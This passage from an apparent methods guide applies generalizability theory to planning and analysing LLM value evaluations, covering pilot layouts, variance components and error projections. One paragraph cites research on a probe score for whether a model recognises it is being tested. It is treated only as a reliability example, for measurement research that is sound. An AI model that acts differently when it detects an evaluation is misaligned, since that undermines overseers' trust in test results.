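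A single-model study has the advantage of estimating that model's own error. The pooled σ²(Δ) is an average over models, and some models are far steadier than others. Lee and Harris call the standard error for one test taker the conditional standard error of measurement, and argue that testing specialists have given it too little attention compared with reliability coefficients. It is the relevant figure for the agency, which is deciding whether to deploy one particular model.

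Suppose the candidate answers each of the 200 scenarios once, with a fixed template, and chooses the sure option in 76% of them. The variance of its 0-or-1 scores is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, which includes the variation between scenarios and the chance variation between samples. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives an absolute standard error of 3.0 percentage points.

The agency only cares about error in one direction, because a model that is more cautious than it looks is no problem under a rule of "at least 70%". A one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore enough:

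76 − 1.645 × 3.0 = 71.1%

The bound is above 70%, so the model passes. Under this rule, a model whose true rate is exactly 70% would pass about 5% of the time. If the requirement were a maximum, such as harmful advice in no more than 2% of cases, the agency would check that an upper bound is below 2%.

Rates close to 0 or 100% need a different formula. If a model gives no harmful advice in 200 scenarios, the estimated standard error is zero, which would imply certainty. The exact binomial calculation gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the harmful-advice rate.

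Random templates make the bound less certain, because an evaluation rarely has many. If differences between three templates account for most of the error, the agency has only two degrees of freedom to estimate it, and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.92.

### Why Φ can mislead about a threshold

Φ uses the right error for judging a model against a threshold, but it measures that error relative to the differences between models, which don't affect whether a particular model reaches 70%.

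Suppose the candidate and every other model have a standard error of 3 points. If the agency tests the candidate alongside a group whose universe scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, Φ is 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0009) = 0.92. If the other models are all similar and the standard deviation is 2 points, Φ is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0009) = 0.31. The candidate's answers, its standard error and the agency's decision are the same in both cases. Φ is undefined if the agency tests the candidate without any other models.

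Groups of similar models are common. On a set of questions that Anand selected for telling systems apart, differences between systems made up 16.6% of the score variance across the whole collection of systems but only 1.9% across ten current frontier models. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same dependence on spread in a simulation of a judge marking answers. The judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%, but a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Lee and Harris note that a standard error depends much less on who else takes the test.

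In the extreme case, nearly every model scores close to 100% on the evaluation. The agency can then be confident that each of them exceeds 70%, but both coefficients are close to zero because the models' scores hardly differ.

Brennan and Michael Kane proposed a coefficient in 1977 that takes account of the threshold. With λ for the cutoff, it adds the squared distance between the mean of all models and the cutoff to the signal:

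Φ(λ) = [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(m) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Brennan derives Φ(λ) from a measure of agreement between two versions of a test. For each person, the measure multiplies the distance from the cutoff on one version by the distance on the other. The product is positive when both versions put the person on the same side of the cutoff, and it grows with the distances. When the mean equals the cutoff, Φ(λ) equals Φ. Φ(λ) rises as the mean moves away in either direction, because most verdicts become easier. In Brennan's analysis of a Californian science assessment with five tasks and one rater, scored from 0 to 4, Φ is 0.67, and Φ(λ) is 0.78 if the mean is half a point below the cutoff.

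The evaluator has to estimate μ from the observed mean, X̄, and error in X̄ makes (X̄ − λ)² too large on average. Subtracting the estimated variance of X̄ corrects this. The correction is small with 100 students, but with six models it can be most of (X̄ − λ)². If the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, σ²(m)/6 alone is 0.0017, while an observed mean five points from the cutoff gives a squared distance of only 0.0025.

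Φ(λ) still describes a group of models. Suppose five models score 95%, a sixth scores 71%, the cutoff is 70% and the standard error is 3 points for each model. Φ(λ) is about 0.98, because the five high-scoring models account for nearly all of the squared distance from the cutoff. The sixth is only a third of a standard error above the cutoff, so the evaluator can't be confident that it passes.

Φ(λ) is also not the probability of a correct verdict, although both lie between 0 and 1. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists whose correct marks were known. For pass marks from four to seven points, the model's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90 to 96% of the time, while Φ(λ) was between 0.52 and 0.74. When calculated from the correct marks, Φ(λ) was between 0.54 and 0.68. Part of the gap exists because Φ(λ) treats the ten checklist points as a sample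 from a larger set, whereas the accuracy figure concerns only those ten. But Zhu also simulated data in which the correct verdict referred to the larger set, and Φ(λ) still differed from the true accuracy by 0.14 to 0.25. An evaluator who reports Φ(λ) should call it a dependability coefficient and give each model's confidence bound next to it.

### Where the 0.8 target comes from and when to use a standard error instead

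Evaluators often plan for a coefficient of at least 0.8, although the theory doesn't supply this number. Psychologists usually trace it to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally considered about 0.80 sufficient for basic research but asked for at least 0.90 when important decisions about individuals depend on a score. Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 as an example target in its chapter on AI evaluation. Choosing a model to deploy is closer to making an important decision about an individual than to doing basic research.

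Kane proposed a ratio that helps interpret the coefficient. It divides the standard error by the tolerance, which is the size of the differences that matter for the decision. Brennan shows that if the tolerance is the standard deviation of the universe scores, a coefficient of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 0.5, so the standard error is half the spread of the models' universe scores.

A generalizability coefficient of 0.8 is a fairly modest standard for ranking models. At that level, the minimum detectable difference is 0.98 times the root-mean-square difference between two models. If universe scores are roughly normal, only about a third of randomly chosen pairs differ by more than that. At 0.9, the share is about half. When a single model is judged against a cutoff, the tolerance is the model's distance from the cutoff, so a ratio of standard error to tolerance of 0.5 means the model is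 two standard errors away.

Equal increases in a coefficient also require very different increases in the number of items. Brennan calculates that, if items are the only source of error, raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 125% more.

A blood pressure study that Brennan reanalyses shows what can go wrong when a coefficient sets the target. Maria Llabre and colleagues measured 40 people three times in a laboratory, three times at home and three times at work to find out how many readings were enough. Their standard seems to have been a Φ of about 0.80. One systolic reading in the laboratory gave 0.84 and six at home gave 0.79, so both plans roughly met the standard, but their standard errors were 4.8 and 6.3 millimetres of mercury. If someone's six home readings average 124, they are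 less than one standard error above a cutoff of 120, which a doctor couldn't tell from Φ alone.

A target standard error is therefore the better goal for a threshold decision, and the agency can derive one from the decision. Suppose it wants a model with a true rate of 76% to have an 80% chance of passing, and a model at exactly 70% to have only a 5% chance. The standard error must then be at most 6/(1.645 + 0.84) = 2.4 points. The agency's 200 scenarios give a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 76% model has only a 64% chance of passing. The agency may accept this because the error would be rejecting a good model, not approving a bad one.

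For ranking a handful of models, the goal is a minimum detectable difference no larger than the smallest gap that would change the choice. If an agency would take the cheaper of two models whenever their scores are within five points, it has no reason to pay for an evaluation that can detect a two-point gap.

A standard error is also easier to estimate, because it doesn't involve σ²(m), the variance between models. With six models, the 95% interval for that variance runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate, even if every score is free of error. Even with Anand's 42 systems, the interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100% of the estimate, while the interval for the minimum detectable difference was about ±7%.

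Coefficients remain useful for comparing evaluations that have different scales. In raw points, Anand's specially selected questions were the least precise of the four sets, with a minimum detectable difference of 1.24. But they also spread the systems over more of the scale, and relative to that spread they were the second most precise. MT-Bench was the least precise relative to spread, although its minimum detectable difference was 0.63 points. An evaluator choosing between two sets of value scenarios for ranking should compare their generalizability coefficients, provided that both coefficients come from the same models and treat the same facets as random.

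## Running the pilot and estimating the variance components

The health agency's minimum detectable difference of 6.8 points came from σ²(ms) = 0.02 and σ²(r) = 0.10, which the agency has to estimate from real answers. The layout of its pilot determines which components the agency can estimate, and the pilot's size determines how precisely.

### The layout

To rank models, the agency needs a pilot in which several models answer every scenario at least twice under every template. Each combination of a model, a scenario and a template is a cell. Six models, 30 scenarios and four templates make 720 cells, and two samples per cell make 1,440 answers.

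Two samples per cell are enough to estimate the chance variance, σ²(r), because the estimate pools the differences between paired answers to the same prompt across all 720 cells. This gives it 720 degrees of freedom. The estimate of the variance between templates has only three, because there are four templates. Extra answers are therefore more useful if they come from additional templates than from additional samples per cell.

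Evaluators should draw the pilot scenarios at random from the same pool that will supply the main evaluation. They are often tempted to pick the most striking ones, which tend to divide models more than ordinary scenarios do and so inflate the estimate of σ²(ms).

The pilot's models should also resemble those in the main evaluation. Messing simulated a steady frontier model and a noisier, cheaper one, and used the components of each to plan an evaluation of the other. Components from the frontier model were off by 55 to 59% for the cheaper one, and components from the cheaper model were off by 127 to 154% for the frontier one. The projections were still right about the most useful change to the design in about nine cases out of ten. An old pilot can therefore suggest whether to add scenarios or templates, but it can't supply a standard error for a new model.

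Every sample needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. The data file should have one row per answer, with the model version, scenario, template, sample number, time, full text and score. Many evaluation tools save only the average for each prompt, which discards the information about σ²(r) unless the scores are 0 or 1 and the file also gives the number of answers.

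### What the pilot can't separate

If a facet has only one level in the pilot, its variation merges with other components.

| The pilot has only one | Components that merge |
|---|---|
| Sample per cell | σ²(r) with σ²(msw) |
| Template | σ²(mw) with σ²(m), σ²(sw) with σ²(s), σ²(msw) with σ²(ms) |
| Paraphrase per scenario | σ²(p:s) with σ²(s), σ²(mp:s) with σ²(ms) |
| Model | σ²(ms) with σ²(s), σ²(mw) with σ²(w), σ²(msw) with σ²(sw) |

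Merging two components does no harm if the planned evaluation would divide both by the same number. An evaluator who takes one sample per cell in the pilot, and plans to take one in the evaluation, gets the right standard error without knowing how much of it comes from chance. However, the evaluator can't tell from the same data how much a second sample would help. Likewise, a pilot with one paraphrase per scenario gives correct projections for any number of scenarios with one paraphrase each, but can't show whether a second paraphrase is worth adding.

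Using a single template is more dangerous, because the evaluator then mistakes part of the error for real differences between models. Suppose σ²(m) is 0.010, σ²(mw) is 0.005 and the remaining relative error of the planned evaluation is 0.0006. A pilot with one template gives a between-model variance of 0.015, the sum of the first two, so the evaluator projects a generalizability coefficient of 0.015/0.0156 = 0.96. If the claim is meant to hold across templates, the true coefficient for an evaluation with one template is 0.010/0.0156 = 0.64. Adding scenarios to the pilot would not reveal the mistake.

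Simpler decompositions have the same limitation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits total noise into prediction noise, which comes from generating different answers to one question, and data noise, which comes from sampling the questions. As Messing points out, this split has no term for prompts, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate the effect of wording.

### Solving the mean squares by hand

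Analysis of variance is the oldest way to estimate the variance components, and a small table shows how it works. Each of three models answers each of four scenarios ten times under one fixed template. Each entry is the share of those ten answers in which the model chose the sure option.

| | Storm | Flood | Fire | Outbreak | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
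| Model B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A mean square is a sum of squared departures divided by its degrees of freedom.

1. Models: the model means differ from the grand mean by 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The squares add up to 0.08. Multiplying by the four scenarios behind each mean gives 0.32, and dividing by two degrees of freedom gives MS(m) = 0.160.
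2. Scenarios: the departures are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, and their squares add up to 0.06. Multiplying by three models and dividing by three degrees of freedom gives MS(s) = 0.060.
3. Interaction: each cell has a remainder that its model mean and scenario mean don't explain. For Model C and the flood it is 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.2. The twelve squared remainders add up to 0.14, and dividing by six degrees of freedom gives MS(ms) = 0.0233.
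4. Sampling: a cell with share p has an estimated variance between single answers of p(1 − p) × 10/9, where the 10/9 corrects for estimating p from only ten answers. The average over the twelve cells is σ²(r) = 0.207.

None of the first three mean squares is a variance component yet, because each also contains the variation below it. On average over many pilots, they equal:

MS(ms) = σ²(ms) + σ²(r)/10

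MS(s) = σ²(ms) + σ²(r)/10 + 3σ²(s)

MS(m) = σ²(ms) + σ²(r)/10 + 4σ²(m)

The evaluator substitutes the observed values and solves the equations in order, starting with the first. The interaction component is σ²(ms) = 0.0233 − 0.0207 = 0.0026, the scenario component is σ²(s) = (0.060 − 0.0233)/3 = 0.012, and the model component is σ²(m) = (0.160 − 0.0233)/4 = 0.034.

By this calculation, chance accounts for nearly all of the models' apparent disagreement in the table about which scenarios call for caution, including Model C's seemingly unusual caution about floods. An evaluator who skipped step 4 and took 0.0233 as the interaction would expect one answer per scenario to do as well as ten. With one answer, the relative error variance per scenario is actually 0.0026 + 0.207 = 0.21, nine times 0.0233.

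With several templates there are more equations, but they have the same structure. If the evaluator again works with cell averages, the solutions are:

| Component | Solution |
|---|---|
| σ²(msw) | MS(msw) − σ²(r)/n(r) |
| σ²(ms) | [MS(ms) − MS(msw)]/n(w) |
| σ²(mw) | [MS(mw) − MS(msw)]/n(s) |
| σ²(sw) | [MS(sw) − MS(msw)]/n(m) |
| σ²(m) | [MS(m) − MS(ms) − MS(mw) + MS(msw)]/[n(s)n(w)] |
| σ²(s) | [MS(s) − MS(ms) − MS(sw) + MS(msw)]/[n(m)n(w)] |
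| σ²(w) | [MS(w) − MS(mw) − MS(sw) + MS(msw)]/[n(m)n(s)] |

Since every solution subtracts one estimate from another, some come out negative. If MS(ms) had been 0.015 in the small table, σ²(ms) would have been 0.015 − 0.0207 = −0.0057. A variance can't be negative, but a negative estimate doesn't mean the evaluator made an error. When models have no real interaction with scenarios, a pilot of this size gives a negative estimate slightly more than half the time.

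Researchers usually report a negative variance estimate as zero, but there is some disagreement about which value to use when calculating other components that depend on it. Cronbach and colleagues use zero there too. Brennan keeps the negative value in these calculations and replaces it only in the final report, which avoids biasing the other estimates. Many negative estimates, or one far below zero, may mean that the model doesn't fit the data or that the pilot is too small.

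### Restricted maximum likelihood and Bayesian estimation

The hand method needs a complete table with the same number of scores in every cell. Most evaluators now fit a mixed model, a regression that treats some effects as random draws and estimates their variances. The standard technique is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which also works when some cells are empty. Software searches for the variances that make the observed scores most probable, after correcting for having estimated the grand mean from the same data. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the same correction in an ordinary variance. When the table is complete and none of the hand method's variance estimates is negative, REML gives identical answers.

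In the R package lme4, the formula for the full layout is:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|scenario) + (1|template) +
     (1|model:scenario) + (1|model:template) +
     (1|scenario:template) + (1|model:scenario:template),
     data = pilot)
```

Each bracket adds one component. The bracket `(1|model:scenario)` estimates σ²(ms), for example. The line marked "Residual" in the output is σ²(r). With one sample per cell, the evaluator has to leave out the last bracket, or the program will stop with an error. For paraphrases, `(1|scenario:paraphrase)` and `(1|model:scenario:paraphrase)` replace the four brackets that contain `template`. A threshold pilot with one model needs only `(1|scenario)`, `(1|template)` and `(1|scenario:template)`.

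Messing gives a similar formula for several models but enters the models as fixed effects, so the output has no σ²(m) and the evaluator can't calculate a coefficient from it directly. The basic version also has no term for the highest-order interaction, so that interaction goes into the residual even if the pilot has repeated samples. Projections from that version exaggerate the benefit of extra samples, because they divide the interaction variance by the number of samples too. Messing's later comparison of binary models includes a term for each cell.

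REML doesn't produce negative variances. When the best-fitting value would be below zero, the program reports exactly zero and warns of a "singular fit". Messing says this happens routinely when the true variance is small, and recommends reporting it openly. A decision study that treats this zero as the true variance will project no benefit from more templates, even though the pilot may just have been too small to detect their effect.

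Bayesian estimation avoids the false zero. The evaluator gives each standard deviation a prior distribution, which describes the values that are plausible before seeing the data. The software combines this prior with the data to produce a posterior distribution, which shows how probable different values are. Messing suggests a half-t prior, which covers only positive values and favors small ones but still allows large ones. An evaluator whose REML fit gave zero for templates might find that a standard deviation of three or four points is still quite possible.

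The drawback is that the prior affects the estimates, and with only three templates the effect is considerable. For scores of 0 or 1, a half-t prior with a scale of 0.1 makes template effects of ten percentage points plausible. The evaluator should repeat the fit with a scale of 0.2. If the recommended number of templates changes, the pilot has too few templates to determine that number. Bayesian software also returns thousands of plausible sets of variance components. The evaluator can compute the projected coefficient for each set to get a range.

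The R package lme4 is enough for most pilots, and brms, also in R, accepts nearly the same formula for Bayesian estimation. In Python, pymer4 runs lme4 and Bambi fits Bayesian models. The free GENOVA programs, which Brennan and colleagues developed at the University of Iowa, estimate the variance components from the mean squares and also carry out the decision study. Simpler software sometimes gives better estimates. When Messing simulated data whose residual variance differed between temperatures, fitting lme4 separately at each temperature recovered every residual variance to within 0.3%, while a single glmmTMB model substantially overestimated them.

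### How large the pilot should be

The April 2026 version of Messing's paper describes a minimal pilot for one model with 30 scenarios, two templates and three samples, or 180 calls. This pilot is only meant to show which facet matters most. For usable estimates, the appendix sets a minimum of 30 scenarios, three templates and five samples, or 450 calls, and the current version's appendix has the same minimum.

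Messing bases the minimum of three templates on bias, the average error over many simulated pilots. The estimated template variance was on average 4 to 5% too high with two templates and 1 to 4% too high with three or more. But an evaluator runs only one pilot, and its estimate can be far off even if the average is nearly right. With three templates, the 95% interval for the expected mean square runs from about 0.3 to 40 times the observed mean square.

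The following table shows how often a pilot would indicate no template effect at all when one exists, assuming roughly normal effects, σ²(sw) = 0.01 and σ²(r) = 0.10.

| Pilot for one model | Answers | Zero estimate if templates have a standard deviation of 3.2 points | Zero estimate if it is 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 scenarios, 2 templates, 3 samples | 180 | 55% | 39% |
| 30 scenarios, 3 templates, 5 samples | 450 | 39% | 18% |
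| 30 scenarios, 7 templates, 2 samples | 420 | 32% | 8% |

The agency's standard error with 200 scenarios was 3.0 points without any template effect, so a random template effect with a standard deviation of 3.2 points would more than double the error variance. Messing's minimum pilot would miss an effect of that size about four times in ten. A pilot with seven templates and two samples uses slightly fewer calls and detects both effects better, but somebody has to write four more equivalent templates. No pilot of this size can rule out an effect of three points, and an agency that needs to rule one out should use more templates in the evaluation itself, whatever the pilot finds.

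Small pilots are more useful for deciding what to add. Messing simulated the choice between adding templates and adding samples, and using the pilot led to the better choice more than 90% of the time when one source of error clearly dominated. Accuracy fell to near chance when both options would help equally, but a wrong choice then makes very little difference.

The numbers needed also depend on the decision. A threshold decision requires an estimate of σ²(w), and adding models to the pilot doesn't increase its degrees of freedom. A ranking requires an estimate of σ²(mw), which has (n(m) − 1)(n(w) − 1) degrees of freedom, or ten with six models and three templates. Two paraphrases for each of 30 scenarios give 30 degrees of freedom even with a single model, because each scenario provides a comparison between its own two wordings. Two paraphrases per scenario are therefore enough for a pilot,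 and the minimum of three applies only to templates.

Collecting more answers generally improves the estimates of interactions. In Messing's simulations, interaction components needed larger pilots than main effects, and the bias fell below 5% for every component only once the pilot had more than 1,000 answers. The layout with six models and 1,440 answers is large enough by that standard, unlike the one with 450.

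### Scores of 0 and 1

The calculations so far use a linear probability model, which treats a choice between two options as an ordinary number, 0 or 1. Many statisticians would instead fit a logistic mixed model, which describes the log-odds of choosing the sure option, log[p/(1 − p)]. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can't predict a probability above 100%.

A decision study still needs components on the probability scale, because the evaluator averages probabilities. Suppose a model chooses the sure option 50% of the time in one scenario and 99% of the time in another. Its average score is 74.5%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 91%. Dividing a variance component by the number of scenarios gives the error variance of an average on the same scale, so dividing a log-odds component gives the error variance of the average log-odds, not of the reported score.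 The division rule requires uncorrelated effects but not normal distributions, so it also works for scores of 0 and 1.

The logistic residual poses a further difficulty because its variance is fixed by convention at π²/3, about 3.3, rather than estimated from the data. Its share of the total variance therefore depends on that convention as well as on the AI's behaviour.

The two scales can yield very different variance shares from the same data. Messing compared them on ratings from a safety benchmark in which 94% of responses were safe. The interaction between test items and the language models that judged them accounted for 44% of the variance of single scores on the linear scale and 87% on the logistic scale. Near 100%, a small gap in probability corresponds to a large gap in log-odds.

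In the current version of the paper, Messing concludes that the same component dominates on both scales in all three benchmarks. The published figures don't support this for MMLU. On the linear scale, differences between items within a subject contribute most to the error variance of the average, at 35.0%, against 14.7% for prompts. On the logistic scale, prompts contribute most, at 35.7%, against 23.4% for items. The linear shares are the right guide for an average of 0s and 1s, and an evaluator who used them would write more questions, whereas the logistic shares would favor writing more prompt templates.

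Shares of variance also don't carry over from one base rate to another. If scenarios shift the log-odds by a standard deviation of 0.5, they shift a probability p by about 0.5 × p(1 − p). For a model that picks the sure option half the time, this is 12.5 percentage points, and scenarios make up about 6% of the variance of single answers. For a model that picks it 94% of the time, the same shift in log-odds is only 2.8 points, and the share is about 1.4%. An agency that pilots evenly balanced dilemmas therefore can't use those shares to plan a test of harmful advice, which nearly every model refuses to give.

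Messing considers the linear model adequate when rates are between 30 and 70%, and recommends the logistic model as a check at more extreme rates. An evaluator who prefers the logistic model can plan by simulating from it. Each simulation draws random scenario and template effects from the fitted model, converts them to probabilities, generates answers for a planned design, and averages the answers. The standard deviation of these averages over a few thousand simulations is the projected standard error on the probability scale.

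### Faults in the collected data

Estimation software accepts faulty data without complaint, and several common faults produce plausible-looking components.

| Fault | Sign in the data | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cached responses | Long repeated answers match to the last character, and repeats return almost instantly | σ²(r) reads as zero, and chance variation moves to σ²(msw) |
| Temperature 0 or a fixed random seed | Repeats match or nearly match, but take the normal time | σ²(r) is close to zero, and slight preferences look absolute |
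| Repeats within one conversation | Later answers mention or copy the first | σ²(r) is too small |
| Truncated answers | The stop reason is the token limit, and unreadable answers cluster under one template | Template components are too large |
| Refusals recorded as missing | Gaps cluster by model or scenario | Models' averages cover different scenarios |
| Each template run on a different day | Template and date coincide | Changes in the service count as template effects |

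Caching is easy to overlook because it saves money and many evaluation tools do it by default. When a tool receives a prompt it has already sent, it returns the stored answer instead of querying the model again. The repeated samples are then identical, so the pilot seems to show that they are useless, when ten answers per scenario would have halved the agency's minimum detectable difference. Caching occurred in Anand's study of judges, which a later section covers. Evaluators can prevent it by turning the cache off or by including the sample number in the key for each stored answer. The "prompt caching" that providers sell is harmless because it reuses only the processing of the prompt and still generates a new answer.

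Runs at temperature 0 can still differ noticeably. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure shifted results by up to nine percentage points at that setting. Two samples taken within a second of each other may well run on the same hardware and so not show this variation. Making all calls in random order and spreading them over the collection period guards against this problem, and also keeps differences between templates from being confused with differences between dates.

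Truncation has become more common with models that reason before answering, because the reasoning can use up the whole token limit and leave an empty answer. In Messing's MMLU test, a missing instruction had the same effect and would have made prompts look like the main source of error.

Evaluators need to decide what a refusal means before choosing a statistical method to handle it. Suppose a model answers 160 of the agency's 200 scenarios and chooses the sure option in 128 of them. If refusals are missing data, its score is 128/160, or 80%. But the agency's 70% rule counts recommendations of the sure option, and a refusal is not a recommendation. On that reading, the score is 128/200, or 64%, and the model fails. REML will run on the incomplete table, but it assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the answers the model would have given, which is unlikely when a model refuses the hardest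 scenarios.

The safest course is to record refusals as a separate outcome, report each model's refusal rate, and calculate the components both with refusals scored as 0 and with refusals excluded. Messing dropped three refusals from 144 responses, too few to matter. Messing's simulations didn't test missing cells, mixtures of refusals and answers, or rates above 90% or below 10%, so their reassuring results don't extend to a value evaluation with many refusals.

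A fault that affects every answer equally does not show up in any variance component. If the scoring script treats "Programme B" as the sure option in scenarios where it is the gamble, every model's score is wrong, yet the repeats agree perfectly. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise notes that reliability analysis does not detect systematic bias, such as a judge favouring whichever answer comes first. Reading a few dozen raw answers from each model next to their scores takes an hour or two and will catch most such mistakes.

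## Projecting reliability as scenarios, wordings and samples are added

The health agency will use one template, so its projections need no template terms. A developer whose model will serve many operators needs these terms because each operator writes its own instructions. Suppose this developer wants to rank several versions of a model by how cautious they are, and will release a version only if it chooses the sure option at least 80% of the time. The developer runs a pilot, scores each answer 0 or 1, and estimates the following components. The figures are invented.

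| Component | Variance of a single answer |
|---|---|
| Model, σ²(m) | 0.010 |
| Scenario, σ²(s) | 0.030 |
| Template, σ²(w) | 0.001 |
| Model × scenario, σ²(ms) | 0.020 |
| Model × template, σ²(mw) | 0.002 |
| Scenario × template, σ²(sw) | 0.004 |
| Model × scenario × template, σ²(msw) | 0.008 |
| Sampling, σ²(r) | 0.060 |

The variance components add up to 0.135. For scores of 0 and 1, the total should be close to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average score, and 0.135 fits an average of 0.84. If a pilot's total is far from μ(1 − μ), the pilot probably contains a coding mistake.

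Template error depends on two components, σ²(w) and σ²(mw), which together make up only 2% of the total variance. A developer who looked only at this table might conclude that one template is enough.

### Five ways to spend 400 answers

With these components, the two error variances for a crossed design are:

σ²(δ) = 0.020/n′(s) + 0.002/n′(w) + 0.008/[n′(s)n′(w)] + 0.060/[n′(s)n′(w)n′(r)]

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + 0.030/n′(s) + 0.001/n′(w) + 0.004/[n′(s)n′(w)]

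The same rule applies to any number of facets. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies it to a crossed design with patients as the object of measurement and four facets, including language models and templates, which gives 31 effects. Relative error includes every interaction with the patient, absolute error also includes the effects that don't involve the patient, and each of these effects has its own divisor.

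For 80 scenarios, five templates and one sample, the arithmetic is:

| Component | Single answer | Divisor | Average score | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model × scenario | 0.020 | 80 | 0.000250 | both errors |
| Model × template | 0.002 | 5 | 0.000400 | both errors |
| Three-way | 0.008 | 400 | 0.000020 | both errors |
| Sampling | 0.060 | 400 | 0.000150 | both errors |
| Scenario | 0.030 | 80 | 0.000375 | absolute error |
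| Template | 0.001 | 5 | 0.000200 | absolute error |
| Scenario × template | 0.004 | 400 | 0.000010 | absolute error |

The first four contributions add up to σ²(δ) = 0.00082, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.010/0.01082 = 0.92. All seven add up to σ²(Δ) = 0.001405, so Φ is 0.010/0.011405 = 0.88 and the absolute standard error is √0.001405 = 0.037. The model-by-template component, the second smallest in the pilot, is now the largest source of error because the developer divides it by only five.

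The same calculation for five plans, each with 400 answers per model, gives:

| Scenarios × templates × samples | Generalizability coefficient | Φ | Absolute standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 1 × 10 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.069 |
| 400 × 1 × 1 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.057 |
| 20 × 20 × 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.053 |
| 40 × 5 × 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.045 |
| 80 × 5 × 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.037 |

With the same number of answers, the minimum detectable difference between two models is 14.8 percentage points under the first plan and 7.9 under the last.

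The 20 × 20 × 1 plan is nearly as good as 40 × 5 × 2 for ranking but clearly worse for a threshold. The scenario component of 0.030 doesn't affect the ranking, but with 20 scenarios it adds 0.0015 to absolute error, more than half of the total. A developer comparing the two plans by the generalizability coefficient alone would see almost no difference.

The code for such a table is only a few lines long, but it is easy to put a divisor in the wrong place. An exercise in Brennan can be used to test the code. The components are 0.15 for persons, 0.08 for questions, 0.04 for raters, 0.24 for person by question, 0.02 for person by rater, 0.08 for question by rater and 0.16 for the residual. With four questions and two raters, the code should return 0.63 for the generalizability coefficient and 0.52 for Φ.

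### The ceiling with a single template

As the number of scenarios grows, every term with n′(s) in its divisor shrinks towards zero. With one template, σ²(mw) and σ²(w) remain at full size, which gives the highest values the two coefficients can approach:

Generalizability coefficient: 0.010/(0.010 + 0.002) = 0.83

Φ: 0.010/(0.010 + 0.002 + 0.001) = 0.77

A single-template evaluation cannot exceed these values, however many scenarios it uses. The 400 × 1 × 1 plan is already close to them, and another 3,600 scenarios would raise its generalizability coefficient by only about 0.01. Adding a second template raises the limits to 0.91 and 0.87, and using five templates raises them to 0.96 and 0.94. Using a single judge imposes the same kind of limit, which a later section covers.

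This problem can't be seen in the evaluation's own data. Under the 400 × 1 × 1 plan, the usual shortcut divides the standard deviation of a model's scores by the square root of 400. The variance of those scores includes everything that changes between scenarios, 0.122 in the example, so the shortcut gives a standard error of 0.017. The real absolute standard error is 0.057, more than three times as large, because every score contains the same template effect, which therefore adds no variation between scores. Adding scenarios narrows the reported interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value. Messing found this in simulations with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. When a single judge with a single prompt scored the matches, the usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the target value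 only 78% of the time.

In real data the ceiling can be far lower than in the invented example. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a score that researchers use to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The score is computed from the model's internal activations by contrasting prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël put the same task text into 36 different pairs of such framings and used each pair to score four small models from one family. With one pair and one set of items, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, because the models differed much more in how they reacted to the framings than in how they reacted to the items. When Noël repeated the work on two other families, the single-framing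 coefficient was as high as 0.263, so the size of the coefficients doesn't transfer between families, although framings mattered more than items in all three.

The limit of 0.541 is another ceiling, this one set by the items. The 20 scenarios in the developer's 20 × 20 × 1 plan also impose a ceiling. With unlimited templates, Φ would approach 0.010/(0.010 + 0.050/20) = 0.80, and 20 templates already bring it to 0.78.

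Noël's design also shows how easily an evaluator can overcount templates. The 36 pairs came from combining six evaluation framings with six deployment framings. Treating them as 36 unrelated templates gave a coefficient of 0.629 for the full design, while accounting for the shared framings gave 0.257. The same overcounting happens if a developer makes 20 templates by combining five opening lines with four closing instructions. Each opening line appears in four templates, so averaging divides its effect by five, not 20.

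### Paraphrases that belong to one scenario

Suppose the developer instead draws fresh wordings for each scenario from the same pool that supplied the templates, so that only the layout changes. Adding the components that merge gives σ²(p:s) = 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005 and σ²(mp:s) = 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.010. The other components stay as they were, and the error variances are:

σ²(δ) = 0.020/n′(s) + 0.010/[n′(s)n′(p)] + 0.060/[n′(s)n′(p)n′(r)]

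σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + 0.030/n′(s) + 0.005/[n′(s)n′(p)]

Scores may vary more or less across paraphrases of the scenarios than across wordings of the instructions, so a developer who plans to use scenario paraphrases should include them in the pilot.

| Scenarios × wordings × samples | Coefficient, shared templates | Coefficient, own wordings | Φ, shared templates | Φ, own wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
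| 40 × 1 × 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 400 × 1 × 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
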